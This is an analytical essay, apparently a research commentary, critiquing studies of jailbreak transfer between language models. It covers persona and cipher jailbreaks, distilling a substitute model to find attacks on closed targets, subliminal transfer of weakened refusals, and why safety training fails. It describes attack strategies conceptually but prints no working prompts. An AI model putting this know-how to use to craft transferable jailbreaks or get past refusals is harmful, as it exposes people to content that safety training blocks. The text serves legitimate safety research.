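When Angell and colleagues kept only the models with at least 14 billion weights, the trend became much tighter, and transfer rose roughly in a straight line with similarity. In the talk, Angell connected this with the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which larger and more capable models should be more alike. Another possible explanation is that small models often misunderstand disguised requests, which adds failures unrelated to safety. The trend is based on little data, since only six models are that large: three Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma, which form 15 pairs.

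### Persona and cipher jailbreaks

In the conference version of the paper, Angell and colleagues also found that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. They argue that natural-language attacks exploit the representation space that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

That explanation fits the finding, but persona jailbreaks also work more often overall. Suppose one kind of jailbreak works on 40% of inputs for a given target and another works on 5%. The first will transfer about eight times as often, even if success on the source is unrelated to success on the target. A fair comparison has to measure, for each kind, how much knowing the result on the source improves the prediction of the result on the target.

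Cipher jailbreaks also require the model to decode the request. In the talk, Angell showed a model that misread a scrambled request and gave ordinary advice about remote access instead of the malware the user wanted. A cipher may therefore fail to transfer because the second model cannot decode it, however similarly the two models represent ordinary text.

Persona jailbreaks do not transfer everywhere either. The jailbreak with the largest gap between models was a persona one. Angell recalled that it worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and the Gemma 2 models, but was not very strong against the rest. Its success did not depend on model family, so something other than general similarity determined where it worked.

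### What a ranking leaves out

AUROC measures how well one model's scores rank the results on another, not how often attacks succeed. Suppose someone tries 1,000 jailbreaks on a source model and two targets. If only the ten strongest on the source work on the first target, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though 99% of the jailbreaks fail. If half of them work on the second target, with no relation to their strength on the source, the AUROC is only 0.5.

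An attacker would prefer the second target. Angell said in the talk that success rates on the 20 models were "actually pretty low", so a target with a high AUROC may often resist most attacks. A good ranking still helps the attacker, because trying the few most promising jailbreaks first reduces the risk of a ban. But showing that the target is exposed (premise 4) requires a success rate as well as a ranking.

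Differences between the kinds of jailbreak can also raise the AUROC. If some of the 33 kinds work well on every model and others work poorly on every model, they will rank in roughly the same order on any two models. This may explain some of the strong transfer between dissimilar models. Calculating the AUROC separately within each kind of jailbreak would remove this effect.

### How many independent results there are

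Angell and colleagues describe 380 pairs of models, counting each pair once in each direction. The similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same in both directions, so there are only 190 distinct points. Of these, 57 pair models from the same family and 133 pair models from different families.

The 190 points are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. A tiny model might represent text crudely and also misread many jailbreaks. All 19 of its pairs could then show low similarity and weak transfer, and the plot would slope upwards without any shared flaw in the representations. The trend was tighter when the small models were left out, which makes this explanation less likely and supports Angell and colleagues' account, although only 15 points remain.

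The overlap also affects the finding that no very similar pair showed weak transfer. If, hypothetically, a fifth of all pairs showed weak transfer regardless of similarity, the chance of finding no weak pair among 20 independent, very similar pairs would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If those 20 pairs came from so few models that they carried only as much information as five independent pairs, the chance would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Shuffling the models' identities many times and recalculating the trend would show how often a pattern as strong arises by chance.

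### Harmless prompts at one layer

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity between models on harmless instructions so that refusals would not affect it. An audience member at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent such prompts almost identically before and after refusal training but refuse very differently, and suggested using harmful or borderline requests instead.

Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker form of similarity, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result. This answers one worry well, because with harmful prompts the similarity measure would partly reflect whether two models refuse the same things, and its link with shared jailbreaks would be nearly circular.

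However, all 20 models in the study had already had safety training, so it included no pair like the one the questioner described. The absence of weak transfer among its similar models therefore doesn't rule out weak transfer in such pairs. There is also direct evidence that models can become less similar on harmful prompts while their similarity on harmless prompts barely changes. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models relate the same prompts to one another and runs from 0 to 1. For one pair of models, CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts but changed by only 0.01 on harmless prompts, so a measure based on harmless prompts would have barely detected the change.

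Research on other kinds of transfer is mixed. According to *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), Oozeer and colleagues transferred refusal from one small model to another by translating the internal direction that controls it, which suggests that models represent refusal in related ways. The same paper cites Usama and Chang, who found that information shared across models can have little influence on their predictions. So two models may represent the same recipes as similar without this affecting how they respond to a jailbreak.

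The choice of layer is a separate problem, because Angell and colleagues fixed it at 80% of each model's depth after finding that this depth predicted transfer best. Choosing a setting by its result makes the result look stronger than it would on new models, though how much stronger depends on how many depths they tried and how much those differed. They could have chosen the depth on half of the models and tested it on the rest. The conference version of their paper reportedly adds checks at other layers and with other numbers of neighbours, which would answer part of this objection.

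### Rare failures that ten responses miss

Ten responses are more than most jailbreak researchers collect, but Angell called them "nowhere near enough" in the talk. If a model gives harmful help once in 1,000 responses, the chance of seeing it in ten tries is about 1%.

In the later paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the same 313 requests to five models without any jailbreak. When they took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 responses per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen up to about 1,000 responses per request, after which Qwen looked safer.

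Both models were in the earlier study, which would have recorded most of these rare failures as successful refusals. The same shortage of samples makes the jailbreak success scores noisy. Random noise tends to weaken correlations, so it is unlikely to have caused this one. But more sampling could move the AUROC for any pair in either direction, and a target that looks safe after ten tries may fail against an attacker who can make thousands.

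### Family and shared data

Models from the same family tend to be more similar, likely because developers may train them on the same data or distil one from another, as Angell said in the talk. This shared history could also leave them with the same gaps in safety training. Family would then produce both the similarity and the transfer, without either having to cause the other. A plot that combines same-family and different-family pairs could show transfer rising with similarity even if there were no such trend within either group.

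Wertheizer and colleagues separated the groups. They ran automated searches for nonsense strings that jailbreak a source model, then recorded how often the strings worked on other models. Their correlations between similarity and transfer cover about a dozen models in three families, with outliers removed. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if more similar pairs always show more transfer and −1 if they always show less.

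| Measure of similarity | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, on harmful prompts | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

The link between model similarity and jailbreak transfer was strong on every measure within families, but it reversed between families, and the reversal was statistically significant each time. Wertheizer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that shared representations underlie transfer, and build a defence on that idea.

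The right-hand column matters more for the June argument, because an outsider attacking a closed model will usually have to start from another developer's model. If similarity does not help attacks transfer between families, it is a poor guide to choosing a substitute from another family. The numbers do not show that similarity protects a target, though, because some models are easier to jailbreak than others whatever the source. Before any defence, 36% of the transferred attacks worked on Mistral 7B. If a weak target like that also happened to be unlike models from other families, its weakness alone could make the correlation negative.

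The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. A success rate rises when the target is weak in general, but an AUROC need not, because it measures only how well the source ranks the jailbreaks. More similar models could therefore rank jailbreaks more alike even if success rates are highest on the weakest targets, similar or not. Angell and colleagues also used a fixed set of 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of them unlike the automated strings that Wertheizer and colleagues tested.

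Image jailbreaks need much greater similarity between models to transfer than text jailbreaks do. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports little or no transfer between models that take both images and text, even when they had the same vision component or the same language model. Jailbreaks transferred partially only between copies with the same pretraining and slightly different later data, and between stages in the training of one model. In the 20-model study, text jailbreaks transferred well between some dissimilar models, so an outsider's substitute does not always have to be almost identical to the target.

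*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) mentions earlier research on image classifiers by Demontis and colleagues, who linked transfer to the complexity of the models and to how similarly their outputs respond to small changes in the input. Models with similar representations may also share those properties, and observing more pairs of models cannot show which property matters. Angell acknowledged in the talk that similarity might be only a proxy for whatever drives transfer, and gave that as the reason for the next experiment, which used distillation to make models more similar on purpose.

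## Does distillation cause the transfer?

Angell and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's harmless answers to make the two models more alike. They then checked whether the similarity had increased, and whether jailbreaks that worked on the student had become more likely to work on the teacher. This tests premises 1, 2 and 4 together: an outsider trains the substitute, the training brings it closer to the target, and the target becomes more vulnerable.

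### Three students and what they learned from

In each of the three pairs, the teacher and student came from different model families. Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B (8B means 8 billion weights). The student was always the smaller model because, as Angell explained in the talk, anyone attacking a leading closed model would have to use a smaller one.

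Most of the training data was the teacher's answers to the 52,000 harmless instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset. The rest was 5,120 refusals that the student wrote before training, ten for each of 512 harmful requests. The student then trained on the whole mixture once. The teacher never received a harmful request.

The training data includes refusals because training on harmless answers alone wears away a model's safety training. When an audience member asked what happened without them, Angell said the student's safety training broke completely, much as the medical copy described earlier lost most of its refusals. A student in that state would be useless as a substitute for finding jailbreaks.

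Premise 1 still clearly holds. Fifty-two thousand answers are about 0.3% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers, so a provider watching for bulk copying would have much less to notice. In the talk, Angell gave figures about a tenth as large, roughly 5,000 answers and 500 refusals, with the same ten-to-one ratio. All the experiments in the June paper, including the tests on 20 models, took less than two weeks on a single server.

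### Similarity and transfer both rose

In every pair, similarity rose steeply early in training and levelled off well before the end. The largest pair went from 0.28 to 0.42 on the shared-neighbour measure, and the other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. A score of 0.28 means that two models share, on average, about 44 of an instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, and 0.42 means about 59. These gains are large, since few pairs among the 20 original models scored above 0.5.

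When Angell and colleagues distilled a Llama model with 8 billion weights into one with 3 billion from the same family, the similarity hardly changed. They suggest that the student's capacity limits the similarity, and that models in the same family start close to that limit because of their shared history.

In the first experiment, Angell and colleagues measured similarity on 10,000 Alpaca instructions, and the training mixture included all of Alpaca. If they kept the same measuring set, the student had already trained on the teacher's answer to every instruction in it, and some of the similarity gain might disappear on unfamiliar text. Premise 2 still looks likely to hold for unrelated models, but instructions from outside the training data would have been a cleaner test.

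Transfer also rose in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues first used the fixed set of 10,329 inputs from the earlier experiment. In the talk, Angell called the gains on this set "a little bit marginal" overall, though larger for the pair with 14 and 27 billion weights. The team then ran an automated search for jailbreaks on each student before and after distillation. Jailbreaks found on the distilled student transferred better every time. Angell described this improvement as marginal for the smallest models, close to 50% for larger ones, and greater still for the largest.

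Those percentages are relative. Success rates in this work were low, and a rise from 10% to 15% is also a 50% increase.

Model size may not explain the pattern either. The largest pair was also the only one with a Gemma teacher and the one in which similarity rose most, so three pairs are too few to separate these influences. When a questioner pointed out that larger teachers were paired with larger students, Angell guessed that the student's size mattered more. Angell and colleagues list the small number of pairs, the single round of training and the single type of automated attack among their limitations.

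### A filter that moves with the student

The transfer score in this experiment differs from the AUROC that Angell and colleagues used for the 20 models. Write $A$ for the set of jailbreaks, $\mu$ for a jailbreak's strength and $\delta$ for its success, as before. For a chosen threshold $t$, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{|\bar{A}|}\sum_{p \in \bar{A}} \delta(p, \text{target}), \qquad \bar{A} = \{\,p \in A : \mu(p, \text{student}) \ge t\,\}$$

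The researchers kept the jailbreaks whose strength on the student passed a threshold, then averaged their success on the target. They repeated this for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

Distillation doesn't change the target, so each jailbreak works exactly as well on it afterward as before. If the set of jailbreaks is fixed, then apart from sampling noise, $R$ can change only because different jailbreaks pass the threshold. The introduction to the June paper describes jailbreaks becoming "more effective on the teacher", which cannot be literally true of the fixed set.

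A changed selection can still be a real improvement. If the student has become a better guide to the target, the jailbreaks that pass the threshold will be the right ones. But $R$ also rises when the student has merely become harder to jailbreak across the board, as this invented example shows:

| Jailbreak | Success on the target | Strength on the student before distillation | Strength on the student after |
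|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all four jailbreaks count before distillation, and their average success on the target is 0.5. After distillation, only A and B count, and their average is 0.9. The average rises only because every jailbreak lost 0.3 of its strength on the student, which put the other two below the threshold. The student still ranks the four in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. An attacker would now send two jailbreaks to the target instead of four, and would gain no new ones.

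That attacker does save two failed attempts, which matters if failed attempts lead to a ban. The score is sensible for this purpose as long as it comes with the number of jailbreaks that pass. Suppose 200 pass before distillation and 10% of them work on the target, while 100 pass afterwards and 15% work. The success rate rises by half, but the number of working jailbreaks falls from 20 to 15.

Distillation could also have weakened the student's refusals, despite the 5,120 examples. More weak jailbreaks would then pass the threshold, which would tend to lower the score, so the rise would understate how much the student had improved as a guide. Counting the jailbreaks above each threshold at each stage of training would show which of these happened.

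This objection applies less to the automated search, which produced different jailbreaks for the original student and the distilled one, so the target did face new inputs. But the threshold still applies, so the score still depends on how hard each student was to jailbreak. Angell and colleagues also used the "best" saved version of each student from the distillation run. If they chose it by transfer, that choice raised the figure a little more.

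### Was it the teacher, and was it similarity?

Even if a better measure confirmed the rise in transfer, the teacher's answers might not be the cause. One way to check would be to train the same original Qwen model on Gemma's answers instead of Llama's, with the same refusals mixed in. If jailbreaks found on that student also transferred better to Llama, the cause would be something that any such training does, such as making the student a little more cautious.

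The June paper includes no such twin. Angell and colleagues already had all 20 models' responses to the fixed set, so they could more easily have tested whether the jailbreaks that were strong on the distilled student worked better on its teacher alone or on all the models.

The within-family runs come closest to a control, because they used the same kind of training and similarity did not change. If transfer also stayed the same, similarity would look much more likely to be the cause, but Angell and colleagues don't report transfer for those runs.

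Even if training on the teacher's answers did cause the rise in jailbreak transfer, it may not have done so by changing the student's representations. Distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher's text, not its internal activity, so the student's representations change as a side effect of learning to answer differently. Either change could help jailbreaks transfer.

The similarity measure does not separate the two very well. It is taken at the last token before the answer begins, so two models may score as more similar because they have learned to open their answers in the same way.

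*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which proves that two networks can agree in their outputs and differ inside, also reports an experiment on language models. Its attacks altered a model's internal activity directly, and they jailbroke the model they were built for but failed on others. The later conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that such attacks transfer only when the models' internal geometries correlate. Angell and colleagues used only text jailbreaks, which can transfer between two models that merely behave alike. An attack on internal activity that failed before distillation and worked afterwards would be much better evidence that the representations had aligned.

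Timing is another reason to doubt that similarity drives transfer. If it did, we would expect the two to rise and level off together, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer curves do not follow the similarity curves one-to-one. They think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the behaviour of the whole model. That is reasonable, but it means that the similarity they measured and raised captures at best part of the cause.

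Angell and colleagues have changed their wording on whether distillation causes the transfer. The June introduction says that the induced similarity "causally improves" transfer. The revised preprint's abstract says that increasing similarity through benign distillation "causally increases transfer", while the conference paper's abstract uses "systematically increases transfer".

"Systematically" describes the evidence better than "causally", because transfer rose in each pair and at each threshold. "Causally" can be defended if the cause is the whole training procedure, since the scores were higher after it than before. It is too strong if the cause is supposed to be similarity, because Angell and colleagues never changed similarity without also changing the student's answers and refusals. In the talk, Angell said more modestly that raising both would give "more evidence for our hypothesis".

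### The student that became safer

Angell also tested the well-known persona jailbreak that showed the largest gap between the 20 models. Its strength averaged almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B over the 313 harmful requests, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse requests that used the jailbreak, whose average strength fell sharply.

This makes some sense if distillation moves a student towards its teacher's way of representing text, because the student should then pick up the strengths and weaknesses that come with it. Angell offered roughly that explanation, and described the change as happening without any direct safety training.

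The 5,120 refusals complicate that description. They made up about 9% of the training examples and, like safety training, taught the student to refuse harmful requests. The student had written them itself in response to undisguised requests, so they taught it nothing about personas, but the extra practice at refusing might still have spread to disguised requests. Angell said the improvement did not occur when the team left the refusals out.

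One audience member wondered whether this jailbreak was a special case that the training had happened to patch, and Angell agreed that nobody should draw "wild conclusions" from it. Another suggested that distillation might have erased a vulnerability, that it might have passed on the teacher's ability to resist, or that the resistance might be a side effect of further training on almost anything. The questioner said that testing a teacher without Llama's resistance would help to tell these apart, because a student could not learn resistance from a teacher that lacked it. Angell replied that the team did not have enough evidence to distinguish the last two explanations.

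In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues distilled refusals from o1-mini, a safer, closed OpenAI model, into three downloadable models to try to protect them against jailbreaks in many languages. All three students instead became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The Qwen student in the earlier experiment, by contrast, became safer, at least against one jailbreak, after training on harmless answers and its own refusals.

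The safer student also brings back the selection problem. Before distillation, this jailbreak was strong on the student and weak on the target, so its 313 inputs pulled the transfer score down. Once the student refused them, they dropped out of the average. Suppose 1,313 inputs passed the threshold at first, these 313 all failed on the target, and the other 1,000 had an average success of 0.4 on it. The score would be 400/1,313, or about 0.30. After the 313 dropped out it would be 0.40, a rise of almost a third, even though no new jailbreak worked on the target. The real numbers may be quite different, but losing these inputs must raise the score for any jailbreak that the student learns to resist and the target already resisted.

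### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Angell compared these results to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student model on the remaining sequences. The student came to favour the same animal. Angell found this setup "very similar" to benign distillation, where harmless answers seem to transfer unrelated weaknesses or strengths.

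Cloud and colleagues traced the effect to a shared starting point, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified calculation shows why that would matter. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let the teacher then acquire its trait through a small change $\Delta$ in those weights. Pick any set of inputs, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on them respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

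$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any inputs, even strings of numbers, cannot move the student away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and will usually move it closer. This guarantee no longer holds if the two models start from different weights, because the student then has its own matrix $J'$ and the overlap becomes $\eta\,\Delta \cdot J'^\top J \Delta$, which can be positive or negative.

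Distillation can transfer unsafe behaviour in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to varying degrees by altering the models' internal activity. Each weakened model then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the answers. A control copy was trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers gave every model 100 harmful requests and counted the unsafe responses.

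| Model | Unsafe responses, teacher | Unsafe responses, student | Share of the damage passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unaltered | 1% | 2% (control) | – |
| Llama 2, weakened | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2, weakened further | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2, weakened most | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, unaltered | 4% | 6% (control) | – |
| Qwen 2.5, weakened | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, weakened further | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
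| Qwen 2.5, weakened most | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The last column divides the student's increase over the control by the teacher's increase over the unaltered teacher. In the bottom row, that is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The Llama students kept nearly all their safety until the teacher had lost most of its own, whereas the Qwen students lost theirs step by step. For Llama, 0.25 is more reliable than 0.32 because 19% of the most weakened teacher's outputs were broken text.

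Konig and colleagues ran the control that the June experiment lacked, so they can attribute the students' lapses to the altered teacher rather than to fine-tuning in general. Their result makes it more plausible that harmless answers can carry something relevant to safety. But their teacher and student always started as the same model, and they limit their conclusions to distillation within a model family. Angell and colleagues saw their gains between families, where subliminal learning is weakest.

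Studies disagree about how weak the transfer is. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to Alpaca instructions, the same dataset the June paper used. The teacher was good at counting letters, and a student that started from the same model gained up to 32.5 percentage points on that task. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

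*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect across model families. Researchers told a Qwen model to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. A Llama student trained on those sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

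Tang and colleagues looked for the effect more systematically in small models. They found that it could occur even when teacher and student differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, though it was usually much smaller. Among students that picked up an animal preference more strongly than any control, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, and 2.5 points when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo.

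*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why traits transfer better between related models than unrelated ones. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and pushing the model along that direction makes it better at predicting text from a teacher with the trait. A direction from one OLMo model also worked in a closely related OLMo model, but directions did not work across model families.

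Most of this evidence concerns numbers, so it doesn't count for much against subliminal learning as the explanation for the June result. Ordinary language seems to transfer traits better. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues, who found that a trait could cross model families through natural text, which is what Angell's students learned from. The answers were also probably not as unrelated to safety as numbers are to owls. A harmless answer shows how the teacher hedges and when it adds a warning, and a student may learn these habits by ordinary imitation rather than subliminally.

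*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), from the University of Chicago, argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, which is what Angell and colleagues did. Four months later, Tang and colleagues did find subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million. If the Chicago result holds for larger models, the gains in Angell and colleagues' June paper have some other source.

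### Targets that anyone can download

Attackers don't need a substitute for a downloadable model like the three targets here, because it is easier to search for jailbreaks on the model itself. The targets stood in for closed models, which differ from them in ways that could matter.

The teachers in the June experiments had roughly one to two and a half times as many weights as their students. The gap is probably much larger between a leading closed model and any student an outsider can afford to train, and the student's capacity may limit how similar the two can become. Closed models may also have classifiers around them, which these targets lacked. Angell said in the talk that automated strings of the kind used on the distilled students no longer work well on most current models, so the larger of the two gains came from a type of attack that is going out of date.

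## Poor generalisation or flawed representations: two explanations of why jailbreaks work

If distillation makes jailbreaks transfer better, a substitute can pick up some of its target's weaknesses. That would not explain why the target has them. Premise 5 depends on the explanation, because it holds that stronger safety training cannot remove the exposure. In the June abstract, Angell and colleagues contrasted two explanations. On the generalisation account, safety training teaches a model to refuse requests like its training examples, but not requests that differ much from them. On the representation account, which they favour, jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text.

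### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known version of the generalisation account. It proposes two failure modes, but the June abstract mentions only one.

Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model may learn from pretraining to read encoded text and follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains no encoded harmful requests, so the model can follow such a request but has not learned to refuse it.

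Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write an input that makes these aims conflict, for example by demanding a style of answer in which a refusal would be out of place. Instruction training favours the demanded style, and pretraining makes a refusal unlikely once an answer has begun that way. The attack can work even if the model has seen many examples of the harmful request.

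Wei and colleagues tested 30 kinds of attack, most of them built from these two ideas, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. An attack that restricted how GPT-4 could phrase its answer worked on 8 of the 32 requests, while a control that reversed the restrictions worked on none. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude.

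Combined attacks worked best in Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4. Three attacks succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests when used separately and on 56% when combined, and adding further constraints raised the rate to 94%. Mismatched generalisation predicts this, because a combined attack is further from the training examples than its parts are. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is built around the same prediction, that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. But combining attacks also increases the pressure on the model to comply, so the result fits competing objectives equally well.

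One weakness of this account is that nobody outside the companies knew what the safety training contained. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. If the main evidence that an input lies outside the training examples is that the model fails on it, mismatched generalisation can explain any successful jailbreak after the fact. The account needs a separate measure of how far an input lies from the examples to make testable predictions.

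This account is also gloomier than the June abstract suggests. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data alone will not solve the problem, because larger models gain new abilities that safety training must then cover, and because the conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method was the basis for GPT-4's. That method penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, so it traded safety against pretraining by design. Someone could therefore doubt that today's safety training will ever be enough without believing that representations are flawed.

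### Three meanings of "flaw"

The June paper does not say what the flaw consists of. It could be at least three things, and they have different consequences for premise 5. A simplified model of refusal helps to separate them. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers with which a model represents a request $x$, and suppose that the model refuses when

$$w \cdot \phi(x) > b$$

The list $w$ sets how much each number in the representation counts towards refusing, and $b$ is a threshold. In this picture, pretraining mostly shapes $\phi$ and safety training mostly sets $w$ and $b$, although the division is less clear in real models.

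A representation can be flawed because it lacks information. The model may represent a disguised harmful request exactly as it represents some harmless one. Then $\phi$ is the same for both, and so is $w \cdot \phi$, whatever $w$ is. If safety training changes only $w$ and $b$, the model must refuse both requests or answer both. This meaning of "flawed" gives premise 5 its strongest support.

A jailbreak may work even when the model represents the harm correctly, because something else outweighs it. Suppose the representation contains one number for harm, $h$, and one for pressure to comply, $c$, and the model refuses when $h - c > 0.5$. It refuses a plain harmful request with $h = 1$ and $c = 0$. If the same request is put in a role-play that raises $c$ to 0.8, the difference falls to 0.2 and the model answers. The fault here is in the refusal rule. If safety training changed the rule to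 $h > 0.5$, the model would refuse both versions and still answer harmless role-play.

**Interference.** A network can represent more features than it has numbers by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The smallest case puts three features into two numbers, with directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

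Let $v_1$ stand for harm, and let the other two directions stand for harmless features, such as a medieval setting and a numbered list. A harmful request with neither feature has the representation $(1, 0)$. If both features are present at half strength, the representation becomes $(0.5, 0)$, which indicates half as much harm. At full strength, the three directions cancel to $(0, 0)$, the same representation as an empty request.

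To protect the harm feature, a developer would have to give it a direction of its own and squeeze the other features closer together. This is a possible reason for the claim premise 5 depends on, that a model could not become safer without becoming less capable. The loss of capability may be small, though. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and reserving one of them for harm would hardly be noticeable. The loss would be larger if harm consists of many separate features, such as poisons, fraud and malware, that each need protection.

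Override is compatible with the generalisation account. If a model represents harm but fails to act on it, safety training has failed to connect the representation to the model's behaviour, and Wei's failure modes explain how that happens. The June claim of a deeper flaw holds only if there is missing information or interference.

In the February 2026 talk, Angell suggested superposition as a possible explanation for jailbreaks made of automatically generated nonsense strings, since such a string could switch on many features that happen to interfere with refusal. Angell doubted that superposition explained persona jailbreaks, the most successful kind, and suspected that different attacks work in different ways.

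### Whether both can be true

Safety training may generalise badly because the model's representations are flawed. Training on an example mostly changes how a model responds to inputs that it represents in a similar way. If it represents a request for malware and the role-play version of that request similarly, learning to refuse one will help it refuse the other. If it represents the role-play version like an ordinary short story, learning to refuse the direct request will not help. The two explanations are therefore compatible. In the talk, Angell described jailbreaks as exploiting a lack of generalisation, and also suggested that the vulnerabilities lie in the representation space.

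The two explanations imply different results from better training. Suppose a developer adds many disguised harmful requests to the safety training. If jailbreaks work because the earlier examples didn't cover such requests, the model should learn to refuse them, including some new kinds, and still answer harmless requests in the same style. If they work because the model's representations lack the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the model can refuse the harmful ones only by also refusing harmless ones that it represents in the same way. The jailbreak success rate alone would show the same improvement in both cases.

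### Persona and cipher jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues tested the persona jailbreak that later had the largest gap among Angell's 20 models. The table shows the share of the 32 requests on which that jailbreak worked, and the share on which an attack that encoded the request worked.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Persona | 97% | 75% | 0% |
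| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |

Mismatched generalisation explains the results on encoded requests well. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow these requests, and 91% of its answers were too confused to count as either help or refusal. GPT-4 could follow them, so it was easier to jailbreak. The representation account adds little here, because Angell and colleagues attribute cipher jailbreaks to the quirks of individual models in their conference abstract. If that is right, a shared flaw cannot explain why ciphers work, and the June claim about why jailbreaks succeed was too broad.

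Persona jailbreaks are harder to attribute to either explanation. All three models could follow a role-play, so ability does not explain why they responded differently. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and none of their role-play attacks worked on it. More training seems to have closed a gap in the model's earlier training. But Claude also refused a harmless request when they put it inside the same role-play attacks, so it may have learned to refuse the role-play itself without getting better at recognising harm. This result would be the same whether the model's representation lacked the necessary information or contained it but the training was crude.

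Developers had known about role-play attacks for years by the time Angell and colleagues tested their 20 models, yet persona jailbreaks were still the most successful kind. A lack of training examples is therefore probably not the cause. Competing objectives are a better explanation, and Angell gave a similar one in the talk, saying that a persona jailbreak sets helpfulness against harmlessness and pushes the model towards being helpful. The June paper recommends classifiers partly because they separate these two objectives.

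### Same representations, different safety training

A thought experiment distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. Suppose we train two copies of one pretrained model to refuse plain harmful requests, then also train copy A on encoded requests and copy B on persona requests. Assume that the training leaves $\phi$ almost unchanged, so that the copies differ only in $w$ and $b$.

If poor generalisation is the cause, persona jailbreaks should work on copy A and fail on copy B, and encoded requests should do the reverse. Jailbreaks would then transfer badly between the two copies, even though their representations are nearly identical. If instead the information is missing from $\phi$, the extra training should not help either copy, or should help only by making it refuse harmless requests too. Jailbreaks would then transfer well despite the difference in training.

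The results for the 20 existing models cannot distinguish between these predictions, because models from the same family may share both representations and gaps in their safety training.

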